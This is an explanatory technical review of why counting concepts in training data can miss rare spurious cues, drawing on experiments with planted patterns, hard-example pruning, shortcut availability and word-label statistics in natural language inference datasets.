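# Why counting concepts in a dataset misses rare spurious cues, and how inspecting the trained model compares

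## What a spurious concept is and how people look for one

A spurious concept is something that often appears with a class in a machine-learning dataset but plays no part in defining that class. ImageNet, a collection of roughly 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, has a class of fire trucks, and firefighters appear in many of its pictures. A fire truck without firefighters is still a fire truck, so the firefighters are spurious. A classifier trained on these pictures can still learn to use them as evidence. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) shows a classifier that labelled a picture of a peafowl "fire truck" because there was a firefighter in it.

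A "concept" here is a property that someone can name in a word or short phrase, such as "bamboo" or "firefighter". Whether a concept is spurious depends on what the class means, which counting cannot determine. For example, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) collected words that correlate strongly with positive or negative labels in two sets of film reviews. They correlate because the labels record praise and blame. Any search for spurious concepts therefore needs a person or a language model to judge which concepts belong to the class.

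Ordinary testing often misses the problem because developers usually validate a model on held-out data from the same collection. If the shortcut is present in both the training and validation data, as bit-ml's *BEE Aware of Spuriousness* points out, the metrics can look good until deployment. The problem also affects models other than classifiers. *SpurLens* (2025) describes a test of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images in text. When asked to describe photographs, the model reported an absent object in 1.4% of the images that scored low for things that usually appear with that object, and in 8.8% of those that scored high.

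### In the data or in the model

A learned spurious concept is one whose presence in an input changes what a trained model predicts, either by raising or lowering the probability of a class. A dataset can contain a correlation that has no such effect on the model.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, built five small datasets of audio clips, each with five classes. In each dataset, they chose the clips of one class so that a second sound was always present: laughter in the applause clips, wind in the bird clips, male speech in the car clips, female speech in the liquid clips, and a clock in the dog clips. No clip of the other four classes contained the second sound. They trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its recall on test clips with and without that sound. Recall dropped significantly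 in four of the five. For liquids, it fell from 0.847 with female speech to 0.579 without. For dogs, it was 0.791 with the clock and 0.797 without, so the classifier showed no sign of having learned the correlation, even though it was perfect in the training data. With only about 50 dog clips in each test set, though, a small effect can't be ruled out.

In text, whether a model uses a cue also varies from model to model. Ravuru and Srivastava studied MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", the odds of the label "contradiction" are about ten times what they are otherwise (an odds ratio of 10.01). To find out whether a model used a cue, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove the cue without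 changing the correct answer, then measured how far the predicted probability of the associated label fell. For the always/never cue, it did not fall appreciably in either BERT or RoBERTa, two widely used language models. Three other cues for contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the rewriting is imprecise, since an edit that removes one cue changes other things in the sentence too. Still, an odds ratio computed from the dataset is the same for both models, so it could not have predicted the difference between them. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) states that it remains unclear which correlations a network captures during training.

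A model can also be sensitive to a concept that is absent from its developers' own data. Developers often take a model already trained on a larger dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their data. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, trained a model to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people accompanied the dogs but not the cats. They then fine-tuned it on photographs with no people, and it was still highly sensitive to people. They found the same effect without deliberately introducing a bias into the data. ImageNet has a class of tennis balls, and models trained on ImageNet remained sensitive to a yellow disc after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small images whose ten classes include no tennis balls or similar objects. Models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not react to the disc.

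A linear classifier with weights w shows how this can come about. A training step on an example x with label y (0 or 1) changes the weights by a multiple of

(σ(w·x) − y) x

where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The change always points along x. If some direction is missing from every fine-tuning example, the weights in that direction stay as they were. Counting concepts in the fine-tuning data cannot turn up a concept of this sort, because it does not occur there. The inheritance is not inevitable, though: Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it.

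### Support, prevalence and purity

"How common is this concept?" can mean several things, and much of the dispute over rare cues turns on which of them a method measures. Three numbers keep them apart:

- **Support** is the number of training examples that contain the concept.
- **Prevalence** is the share of a class's examples that contain it.
- **Purity** is the share of the examples containing it that carry one particular label.

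The following example uses the class "fire truck" in a dataset of ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes of 1,300 images each. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Concept | Fire truck images with it | Support (whole dataset) | Prevalence | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| street | 650 | 65,000 | 50% | 1% |
| marching band | 13 | 13 | 1% | 100% |

An analyst could score each concept by its prevalence among fire trucks minus its prevalence everywhere else. "Street" would score 50% minus about 5%, or 45 percentage points, while "marching band" would score only 1 point and rank far lower. The analyst could instead measure how much each concept reveals about the label. A random image in this dataset has a 0.1% chance of being a fire truck. That chance rises to 1% if the image shows a street and to 100% if it shows a marching band. Both calculations are correct, but they rank the two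 concepts in opposite order because the first measures how often a concept occurs with the class and the second measures how strongly it indicates the class.

It is not obvious whether a network in training will respond to the marching band or to street scenes. The marching band is perfect evidence wherever it appears, but it appears in only 13 images, and most of those presumably show a fire truck well enough to make the band unnecessary. Street scenes are very common but are weak evidence. Even high values on all three measures don't guarantee that a network will rely on a concept. In the audio experiment, the clock had a support of 400 training clips, a prevalence of 100% and a purity of 100%, yet the classifier did not measurably rely on it.

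Any concept that occurs in exactly one image has a purity of 100%, so a list sorted by purity alone fills up with coincidences. Analysts usually prevent this by requiring a minimum support. Ravuru and Srivastava, who compute prevalence and purity under the names "coverage" and "precision", also require that a cue occur in a minimum number of examples and pass a significance test on two separate portions of the data. They look for cues in a balanced sample of 5,000 examples, drawn for one of their datasets from about 269,000. A concept with a support of 13 may hardly appear in such a sample. Analysts therefore knowingly miss some rare concepts in order to keep out noise.

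"Rare", from here on, means low in both support and prevalence, whatever the purity.

### Four places to look

Frequency-based analysis scores concepts by how often or how strongly they occur with each class, without examining the model trained on the data. The concepts may be words in a text or come from software that describes images, as in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024). Analysts can do this with little compute, before training the model.

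Model-based detection starts from a trained model. One version collects the held-out examples that the model got wrong and looks for concepts that are over-represented among them. This works only if the held-out data contain counterexamples, which are examples that break the correlation, such as a marching band with no fire truck. ImageNet has about 50 validation images per class, so a concept with a prevalence of 1% will appear in an average of 0.5 validation images of its own class, and the validation set may contain no counterexamples at all.

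A second version works from explanations, which mark the parts of an input that drove a prediction. For example, Bolaños and colleagues silenced stretches of each clip to see which ones mattered, had audio models describe the important stretches, and had a language model pick out the descriptions that recurred. They identified laughter and both kinds of speech by name, but wind only as "continuous sound". However, they used 30 clips per class, and a random sample of 30 would miss a concept present in 1% of clips about three times in four.

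A third way to look for spurious concepts is to inspect the trained model's weights. A trained classifier has a set of weights for each class, and under certain conditions an analyst can compare them directly with a concept, as BEE, the method of Păduraru and colleagues, does. This approach doesn't require validation images on which the model makes a mistake.

### CLIP, linear probes and Waterbirds

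The comparison between weights and words relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N texts and adjusts the networks to raise the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two arrows point the same way) of the N matching pairs and lower it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. After training, the text "firefighter" and a photograph of a firefighter have similar embeddings.

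This makes it possible to classify images without further training, by embedding the names of the classes and assigning each image to the nearest name. Radford and colleagues matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an earlier standard network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. With the same method, analysts can type in any concept and estimate whether an image contains it.

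A linear probe is a single layer of class weights trained on the fixed embeddings of a larger model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as measuring instruments and likened them to thermometers placed at different points in a network. For an embedding h the probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the larger model untouched. Each row of W belongs to one class and has as many entries as h. If h comes from CLIP, that row lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, and an analyst can ask how well the weights for "fire truck" line up with the word "firefighter".

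Researchers most often test such methods on the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious concept is the background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. The counterexamples are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water (*SwordBench*, 2026).

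Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network on these images and got 97.3% average accuracy on test data with the same mix of groups as the training set. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and concept where the model does worst, was 60.0%. The failing group is so small that it barely affects the average. Small groups can still have a large effect on training. When Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed the 240 counterexamples, 5% of the training set, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. They also tried CLIP on the test images without training it on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was only 31.5%, which is a reason for some caution about any method that relies on CLIP for measurement.

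Waterbirds has a more basic limitation as a test for finding rare cues, because its spurious concept is very common. A water background has a prevalence of 95% among waterbirds and a purity of 85%, and only the counterexamples are rare. A method can therefore do very well on Waterbirds and still miss a cue that occurs in 13 images.

### The criticism

In the related-work appendix of the BEE paper (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), Păduraru and colleagues argue that methods based on how often concepts occur in each class are prone to miss rare ones, because "their presence can be drowned when averaging scores over a large dataset". They also argue that a concept that data analysis does find may be harder to learn than the class itself, in which case it is "not necessarily imprinted in the model".

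The companion claim is supported by the clock that went with every dog and the always/never cue that neither language model used. The claim that rare concepts get drowned out so far rests on arithmetic alone, and the passage reports no experiment in which a frequency-based method missed a rare concept that a model had learned. The arithmetic is sound for scores that average over a class, as the marching band's single percentage point shows. The same arithmetic does not apply to scores based on purity, which can miss a rare concept because it falls below the minimum support.

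The criticism also matters only if models do learn from so few examples, and an anecdote suggests that they can. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a case from 2020 in which a training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the resulting classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher likelihood for every image with a pink background. To test the criticism properly, someone would have to choose a concept that appears in a known number of training examples, show that a model had learned it, and see where a frequency-based method ranked it on the same data.

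## Cues planted in a handful of training images

Planting a cue in a known number of training images is the most direct way to learn how few examples a network needs to pick it up. Yang and colleagues did this with three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each has ten classes and 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They picked a target class, such as the digit zero, and added the same pattern to a random sample of its training images. They altered between 0 and 5,000 images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and between 0 and 1,000 in CIFAR-10. No other class contained the pattern, so its purity was 100%. Its prevalence could be tiny, since three altered images are 0.06% of the 5,000 aeroplanes in CIFAR-10.

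They used seven patterns. Three were small, such as a square in the top-left corner, and differed in strength. Three were noise covering the whole image, drawn once and held fixed, with pixel values up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale where 1 is the brightest. They made the seventh resemble the digit one to see what happens when a cue overlaps with a real feature of another class.

### The spurious score

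Yang and colleagues wanted a measure that would register a cue before it changed any answers. For each test image x, they compared the probability that the network gave the target class with and without the pattern p. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

f(x + p) − f(x) > ε

where f is the probability of the target class and ε is one divided by the number of classes, so 0.1 for these datasets. An image whose probability of being a zero rises from 2% to 13% counts towards the score, even though the network still calls it something else. Any pattern disturbs a network's predictions somewhat, so the comparison that matters is with a network trained on no altered images.

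With the strongest noise pattern, three altered images raised the score significantly in all six combinations of dataset and target class (three datasets with two target classes each). In some cases, one image in 60,000 was enough. The CIFAR-10 networks learned the pattern even though random shifts and flips during training moved it around. The MNIST networks also learned to associate the pattern that looked like a one with the class zero.

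Other patterns took more examples. Yang and colleagues measured each pattern's strength as the distance between an image's pixel values before and after the pattern was added. On CIFAR-10, this distance was 0.8 to 4.3 for the small patterns and 7.7 to 23.2 for the noise patterns. Across the seven patterns, it correlated with the average spurious score at 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. The type of network also mattered. Fully connected networks learned the strongest small pattern from fewer than 100 altered images, a convolutional network needed somewhat more, and the deeper networks used on CIFAR-10 (ResNets and VGG16) did not learn it. The figure of one to three examples therefore applies to a strong pattern spread over the whole image, but not to a small object in the corner of a photograph.

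Ordinary test accuracy showed almost none of this effect, because the unaltered test images never include the pattern outside the target class. Across all the models, accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST, 85.9% and 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues then added the pattern to every test image outside the target class. The stronger patterns lowered accuracy even on networks trained without the pattern, because they obscured the image. Accuracy fell further once the training data included about 10 to 100 altered images, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the data. The spurious score moved after only one to three images, as one would expect, since it counts small changes in probability.

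### Contexts in natural photographs

Nobody could name fixed noise in a word, so it is not a concept in the sense used so far. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on NICO++, a collection of 55,838 photographs in sixty classes. Each photograph is also labelled with one of six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock or water. They kept 70% of the photographs for training. In each trial they removed all the training images with one context, then put back a few from a single class. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and tested it on images that had this context but belonged to other classes, counting how many it assigned to the chosen class. For example, if autumn appears only with aeroplanes in training, the network might classify a bear in autumn as an aeroplane.

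Ten images, under 0.02% of the whole collection and just under 0.03% of the training set, produced a significant increase in five of nine trials. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in nine on average, so five is good evidence that the effect is real.

The networks may still have used the context in the other four trials, because each comparison rested on five training runs per setting, which is enough to detect only fairly large effects. The appendix reports six of the nine trials at higher image counts, and all six were significant by 100 images, with bicycles on grass needing only 20. The four trials do rule out a fixed number of examples at which a natural cue starts to affect a network, since ten images with a purity of 100% had a clear effect for some pairs of class and context and no detectable effect for others.

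The experiment also made the cue unusually easy to learn, because grass appeared with only one class. In an ordinary photo dataset, grass would appear behind dozens of classes, so its purity would be far lower. A cue such as the pink background behind Tony Blair is closer to the experiment's conditions.

### A linear model of a rare cue

To see why so few examples can matter, Yang and colleagues worked through a case simple enough to solve exactly: linear regression with the labels +1 and −1. Each example has two separate parts. One part holds the feature that defines the class, with strength c and noise of variance σ_c². The other holds only noise, of variance σ_p², except that a share γ of the positive examples also have the cue there, with strength p. The quantity of interest is how far the cue by itself moves the model's output. For small γ, minimising the squared error gives

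shift ≈ (γ/2) × σ_c² / (σ_c² + c²) × p² / σ_p²

(The formula printed in their appendix has p² where c² belongs, which does not follow from the equations they solve.)

The shift is proportional to the product of three terms. The first is γ, the cue's frequency. The second is p²/σ_p², the cue's signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far the cue stands out from what that part of the input normally looks like. The third is σ_c²/(σ_c² + c²), the model's average error on a positive example when it has only the class's own feature to use. Because the terms are multiplied, a very rare cue can still cause a large shift if it stands out clearly enough.

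The table gives the exact solution for c² = 1, σ_c² = 0.5 and p² = 5, values chosen for illustration. The two labels are 2 apart, so a shift of 0.33 is a sixth of the distance between them.

| Share of positive examples with the cue | Signal-to-noise ratio 50 | Signal-to-noise ratio 500 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

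With a signal-to-noise ratio of 50, the cue's effect at first grows roughly in proportion to its frequency, γ. Without noise, the effect jumps from nothing to nearly its full size as soon as γ is above zero, so a cue in 0.1% of the positive examples has almost the same effect as one in 10%. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition and compare it with the steep rise in the spurious score between zero and three altered images. MNIST comes close to the noiseless case in practice, because the top-left corner of an image is nearly always black and a square there stands out almost perfectly.

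Yang and colleagues do not claim that the model describes neural networks. It assumes unlimited data and a perfect solution, so it makes the same prediction for one example as for three. It also predicts that if a cue has no noise, its strength p should hardly matter, and a faint square in a black corner should work about as well as a bright one. But in their experiments, strength mattered a great deal. A network trained for a limited number of steps evidently does not learn every cue that would reduce its error.

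### Which remedies worked

The formula suggests two remedies. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, adds an amount λ to both variances. When σ_p² is close to zero, even a small λ makes p²/(σ_p² + λ) much smaller. In the noiseless column of the table, λ = 0.1 would reduce the shift at 0.1% from 0.33 to 0.009, but the shift at 10% only from 0.36 to 0.28. Weight decay therefore reduces the shift most for rare cues, because only a few examples counteract the penalty. Adding random noise to the training inputs has the same effect, since it raises both variances directly.

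With a suitable setting, both remedies lowered the networks' spurious score and raised their accuracy when the pattern was present, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Neither removed the cue entirely. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, helped only when it was strong enough to reduce ordinary accuracy.

Trying to remove the altered images' influence after training also left the spurious score about as high as before. Yang and colleagues tested two methods meant to make a network forget particular examples without retraining it from scratch. One continues training without those examples for another 70 epochs (passes through the data). The other estimates how the network would have turned out without them and adjusts it accordingly. Continued training probably failed because, once the pattern is gone from the data, further training does little to change the weights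 that respond to it, as with the dog-and-cat model that stayed sensitive to people after fine-tuning.

*Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) reports that networks memorise features that occur only once in the training data. Unlike Yang and colleagues, it finds that regularisation (the family of techniques that includes weight decay) does not reduce this memorisation. The two results may be compatible, because Yang and colleagues averaged their scores over networks trained on 1 to 100 altered images, so an improvement at the higher counts could hide a failure at one. *Unintended memorisation* also finds that memorisation depends on the random seed used in training, so two networks trained on identical data can differ in whether they picked up the cue.

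Yang and colleagues' procedure resembles data poisoning, in which an attacker plants the pattern on purpose. Models trained on poisoned text are also sensitive to small numbers of planted examples. Yang and colleagues showed that networks learn rare cues, but they never ran a frequency-based analysis on their altered datasets, so we don't know from their work whether counting would have found those cues.

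### A few hard images do most of the damage

Yang and colleagues chose the images to alter at random. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, chose them by difficulty and found that this greatly affected the result. They first trained a network on unaltered CIFAR-10 and, after the tenth epoch, recorded its error on each training image as the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. They then made two versions of the training set, each with a vertical line drawn through the middle of 100 images of one class. One version used the 100 images with the lowest error, and the other used the 100 with the highest. They trained a new network on each version, drew the same line on test images of a second class, and counted how many of these each network assigned to the first class.

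The researchers repeated the experiment on text using MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They removed every training example containing a negation word, then added "never" to the end of 100 examples labelled "contradiction". Worst-group accuracy here is the accuracy on test examples that have one of the other two labels and "never" added to them.

| Cue | Support | Prevalence | Added to the easiest 100 | Added to the hardest 100 |
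|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, CIFAR-10 | 100 of 50,000 | 2% | almost no test images misclassified | almost all test images misclassified |
| "Never", MNLI | 100 of 191,504 | 0.17% | worst-group accuracy 55.22% | worst-group accuracy 1.04% |

In both experiments, the cue has the same support, prevalence and purity in the two versions, so any score computed from those counts is also the same. Yet one network ignores the line and the other follows it almost every time. This is stronger evidence against relying on counts than the argument about averaging, because even a frequency-based method that ranked the cue first could not show which network had learned it.

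In the text experiment, adding "never" to the 100 easiest training examples lowered worst-group accuracy by 12 percentage points, from 67.42% with no negation words in training. This result does not quite support Mulchandani and Kim's conclusion that easy examples do not contribute to spurious correlations. They also repeated the image experiment with groups of 100 images at intermediate levels of difficulty. The model's reliance on the line rose more than proportionally with difficulty, so the hardest images contributed much more to it than moderately hard ones.

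The gradient step for a linear classifier, (σ(w·x) − y) x, shows why, because its size depends on the remaining error. If the classifier already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the step is scaled by 0.01. If the probability is 0.2, the factor is 0.8, which is 80 times as large. Each example changes the weights of every feature it contains, including the line. A hard image keeps producing large changes until the classifier can predict the label from some feature in the image, and that feature can be the line. A linear probe also weights examples by their remaining error, and this weighting matches the term in Yang and colleagues' regression that measures the error left by the class's own feature.

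Mulchandani and Kim also tracked reliance on the line during training. When they had drawn it on easy images, the network learned to use it in the first few epochs but later stopped. Every image is hard for an untrained network, so the early reliance makes sense, but the gradient step alone does not explain why it fades. When the line was on hard images, reliance held steady or grew in the second half of training.

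This may also explain some of the variation in Yang and colleagues' results, since a random draw of three or ten images may or may not include a hard one. How hard the images are could matter as much as how many there are, though neither group has tested this.

### Few influential images, even for a common cue

The line and the word "never" were rare cues. Mulchandani and Kim also studied more common ones, and again a small share of the images caused most of the harm. They trained a classifier to tell men from women on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, with eyeglasses on some of the men and none of the women. The main text says that 10% of the men wore glasses, but the appendix lists 2,500 men with glasses and 2,500 without. In both cases the classifier did badly on women with glasses.

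Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses considerably improved the network's accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of these men, starting with the easiest, made no difference. By the appendix's count, that left about 75 men with glasses among some 2,600 men, or about 3%. The cue had gone from common to fairly rare, yet the network relied on it about as much as before. The small number here is the number of images that sustain the correlation, not the number that contain the feature, which in this case could be in the thousands.

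Mulchandani and Kim turned the finding into a procedure. They train a network briefly, rank the training images of each class by error, delete the same share of the hardest images from every class, and train again. The procedure doesn't require knowing what the cue is or which images contain it. On CelebA, it raised accuracy on women with glasses. On Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes in which, for instance, skis and dog sleds both appear with snow and trees, it reduced the number of dog sleds classified as skis. In NC State's press release about the work, *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim explains that the hardest examples tend to be noisy and ambiguous, and so are the most likely to push a network towards irrelevant information.

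The procedure works only if images with the cue are spread evenly over the range of difficulty. A very common cue breaks this condition because the network soon learns to use it, and error on the images that contain it falls. The hardest images are then the counterexamples, and deleting them makes the network rely more on the cue. For such datasets, Mulchandani and Kim instead delete the hardest images among those that contain the cue, which requires labels for the cue. With this rule, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.81% to 90.93%, while average accuracy fell from 98.10% to 92.48%. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.88%. They describe the results as state of the art, but in their own comparison the method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds reached 77.7% on MNLI.

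Deleting hard images is a remedy that does not reveal the cue, so an analyst who applies it to CelebA gets a better classifier without learning about the glasses. The experiments also suggest that methods that search a model's errors can miss the cue. One existing method trains a heavily regularised network and assumes that the images it classifies correctly probably contain the cue and the ones it misclassifies probably do not. On CelebA, this method failed to separate men with glasses from men without, even when half of the men wore glasses.

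### What a difficulty score measures

Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that when a dataset has a dominant cue, an image's difficulty score mostly reflects that cue. This is a problem for ranking images by difficulty, which assumes that the score reflects how hard the object itself is to recognise. The scores they examine include EL2N, the distance between prediction and answer that Mulchandani and Kim also use. On Waterbirds, removing the background changed an image's score substantially, so an unusual background can make an ordinary bird look harder than an unusual bird on a typical background.

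They also analyse a simplified network, very wide and with separate parts for the class's own feature and for the cue. Let β_c and β_s stand for how strongly the network responds to each, and let α be the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. At the start of training, the output from the class's own feature grows at a rate of β_c/2 and the output from the cue at β_s(2α − 1)/2. The network learns the cue faster whenever

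β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

If the cue agrees with the label in 95% of examples, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the real feature to push the loss on the counterexamples above log 2, the loss from guessing by coin toss. The loss on all the other examples falls below log 2. This happens however easy or hard the object is to recognise, and it distorts any score based on the loss.

Their experiments on Waterbirds support this. They trained a new network on only 10% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 39.88% when they kept the images with the lowest EL2N scores and 88.13% when they kept those with the highest. The "hard" images in this dataset are largely the counterexamples, which is why Mulchandani and Kim need labels there. But high scores are not a reliable guide either, since keeping the highest-scoring 10% of MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors,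 gave only 35.19%.

Fazla and Hashemi instead use two scores based on memorization. A training example's memorization score is the probability that a model classifies it correctly when the example is in the training set, minus that probability when it is left out. A high score means that the model did not learn to classify the example from the rest of the data. Computing this score requires retraining for every example, so they approximate it with the example's average loss over training. They train a first network that gives increasing weight to the examples it already fits easily, which pushes it to rely on the cue. They then freeze this network and train a second one on top of its predictions, so that the second learns what the first did not. The average loss under the first network measures how hard the cue is to learn, and the average loss under the second measures how hard the object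 is to learn.

The 100 Waterbirds images that scored highest under the second network had scores very close to those from a network trained on the birds with their backgrounds removed (a cosine similarity of 0.918). Training on the 10% of images that the method selects gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.91%, compared with 81.15% for a network trained on all the data with balanced classes, but average accuracy fell from 97.97% to 92.83%.

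This work has little direct bearing on rare cues. In its analysis, every example has the cue in one form or the other, as in Waterbirds, and its method uses cues common enough for the first network to learn. It is relevant here as a check on Mulchandani and Kim, whose difficulty score is most trustworthy where they measured it before adding the cue, as they did with the line and the word "never". The score is less trustworthy as a general tool for datasets with unknown cues.

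Other work on memorization helps explain why hard examples matter. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) studies a small artificial dataset with a dominant cue. The network learned the cue first and used it to classify most examples correctly. If the examples had no individual features to memorize, the network then learned the real feature to get the counterexamples to the cue right. If they did, it memorized the counterexamples one by one, reached zero training error and kept relying on the cue. *How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) derives a related result for simplified models. It measures memorization by deleting the real feature from a training example and testing whether the model's output still correlates with the label, and shows that this memorization is a natural consequence of the model's generalization error. When a model cannot classify an example from what it learned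 on the other data, it has to store something about that example, and a cue that occurs in only a few images is an obvious candidate.

### Predictivity and availability

Difficulty explains why the same line had different effects on different images, but not why different patterns had different effects when Yang and colleagues added them to the same number of images. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) helps explain this by distinguishing a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label across the training set, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. Counting can estimate predictivity, but availability depends on the cue's form in the input and on the network, and a table of concepts and classes records neither.

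To separate the two, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data. Each example had a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that agreed with it at most that often. They combined both features into a list of 100 numbers. They could make the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution, which didn't change the information it carried about the label. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data, and called the difference the shortcut bias.

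When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. A shortcut that agreed with the label 85% of the time produced a clear bias when Hermann and colleagues made it 64 times as large as the core feature. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, and linear models had very little. For a simplified case, they prove that a linear network has no bias, while a network with one layer of ReLU units (a standard nonlinearity) always favours the more available of two equally predictive features.

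They found the same in images of a circle and a square, whose sizes varied and whose colours indicated the label. ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape, and with a size ratio of 4 it did so even when that shape was less predictive. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that networks learned patterns covering the whole image more readily than small ones. A more recent theoretical paper, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), considers a label that depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. When a simpler spurious cue is also present, a number of examples that would normally be enough for a small network to learn this rule is no longer enough.

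The clearest case in photographs comes from Waterbirds. Hermann and colleagues fixed the predictivity of the bird at 99% and varied that of the background. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 got worse at classifying birds on the wrong background, and its accuracy fell much more steeply than that of the statistically best classifier. They then held predictivity constant and made the background less available by enlarging the bird or by removing patches or colour from the background. Accuracy on the mismatched birds improved. These changes would not have changed a count of how often water appears with waterbirds.

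Hermann and colleagues did not test rare cues, and their definition of predictivity obscures how reliably a rare cue can indicate a class. Suppose a cue occurs in 1% of one of two equally sized classes and never in the other. Its purity is 100%, but a classifier using only this cue would be right just 50.5% of the time, because 99.5% of the examples do not contain it. By their measure, the cue has almost no predictive value. It can still determine how a model classifies the few hard images that contain it, as the line in CIFAR-10 did.

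## Word counts in language datasets

Concepts are easiest to count in text, because each word is a candidate and software can find it without error. Researchers have done much of this counting on natural language inference, the sentence-pair task in MNLI, whose labels are "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), "contradiction" and "neutral". SNLI, an older dataset for the same task, has about 550,000 training pairs. To create them, crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false.

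In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone. Nobody can do the task properly without the first sentence, but the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MNLI's two test sets. Always guessing the most common label is right about a third of the time. The workers had left clues to the label in their wording, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artifacts. For example, a quick way to write a false sentence is to negate the caption or say that the people in it are asleep. "Cat" also went with contradiction, probably because many captions describe dogs. Some clues may come from the instructions, which gave a sample caption about two dogs running through a field and a sample true sentence that mentioned animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors"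 were among the words most typical of true sentences in the dataset.

### Pointwise mutual information and smoothing

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's purity to the label's share of the dataset. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs only in contradictions scores log 3, or 1.10, and a word spread evenly over the labels scores 0. The number of occurrences cancels out, so for any one label PMI ranks words as purity does, with coincidences at the top. A word that has no connection to the labels and occurs k times has a probability of 3^(1−k) of occurring with the same label every time, or one in three for k = 2 and one in 81 for k = 5. In a dataset with 10,000 words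 that occur twice, more than 3,000 would get a perfect score by chance.

Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to every count of a word with a label. A word that occurs n times, k of them in contradictions, then has a smoothed purity of (k + 100)/(n + 300). The words in this table are invented:

| Occurrences | In contradictions | PMI, unsmoothed | Smoothed purity | PMI, smoothed |
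|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 33.6% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.10 | 35.5% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.99 | 76.9% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 0.08 | 35.9% | 0.07 |

Smoothing removes the coincidences and ranks the third word first, as an analyst would want. But it also ranks the word with 10 occurrences, all in contradictions, below a word that is barely more common in contradictions than anywhere else. A word with perfect purity needs 100 occurrences to reach a smoothed purity of 50% and 700 to reach 80%.

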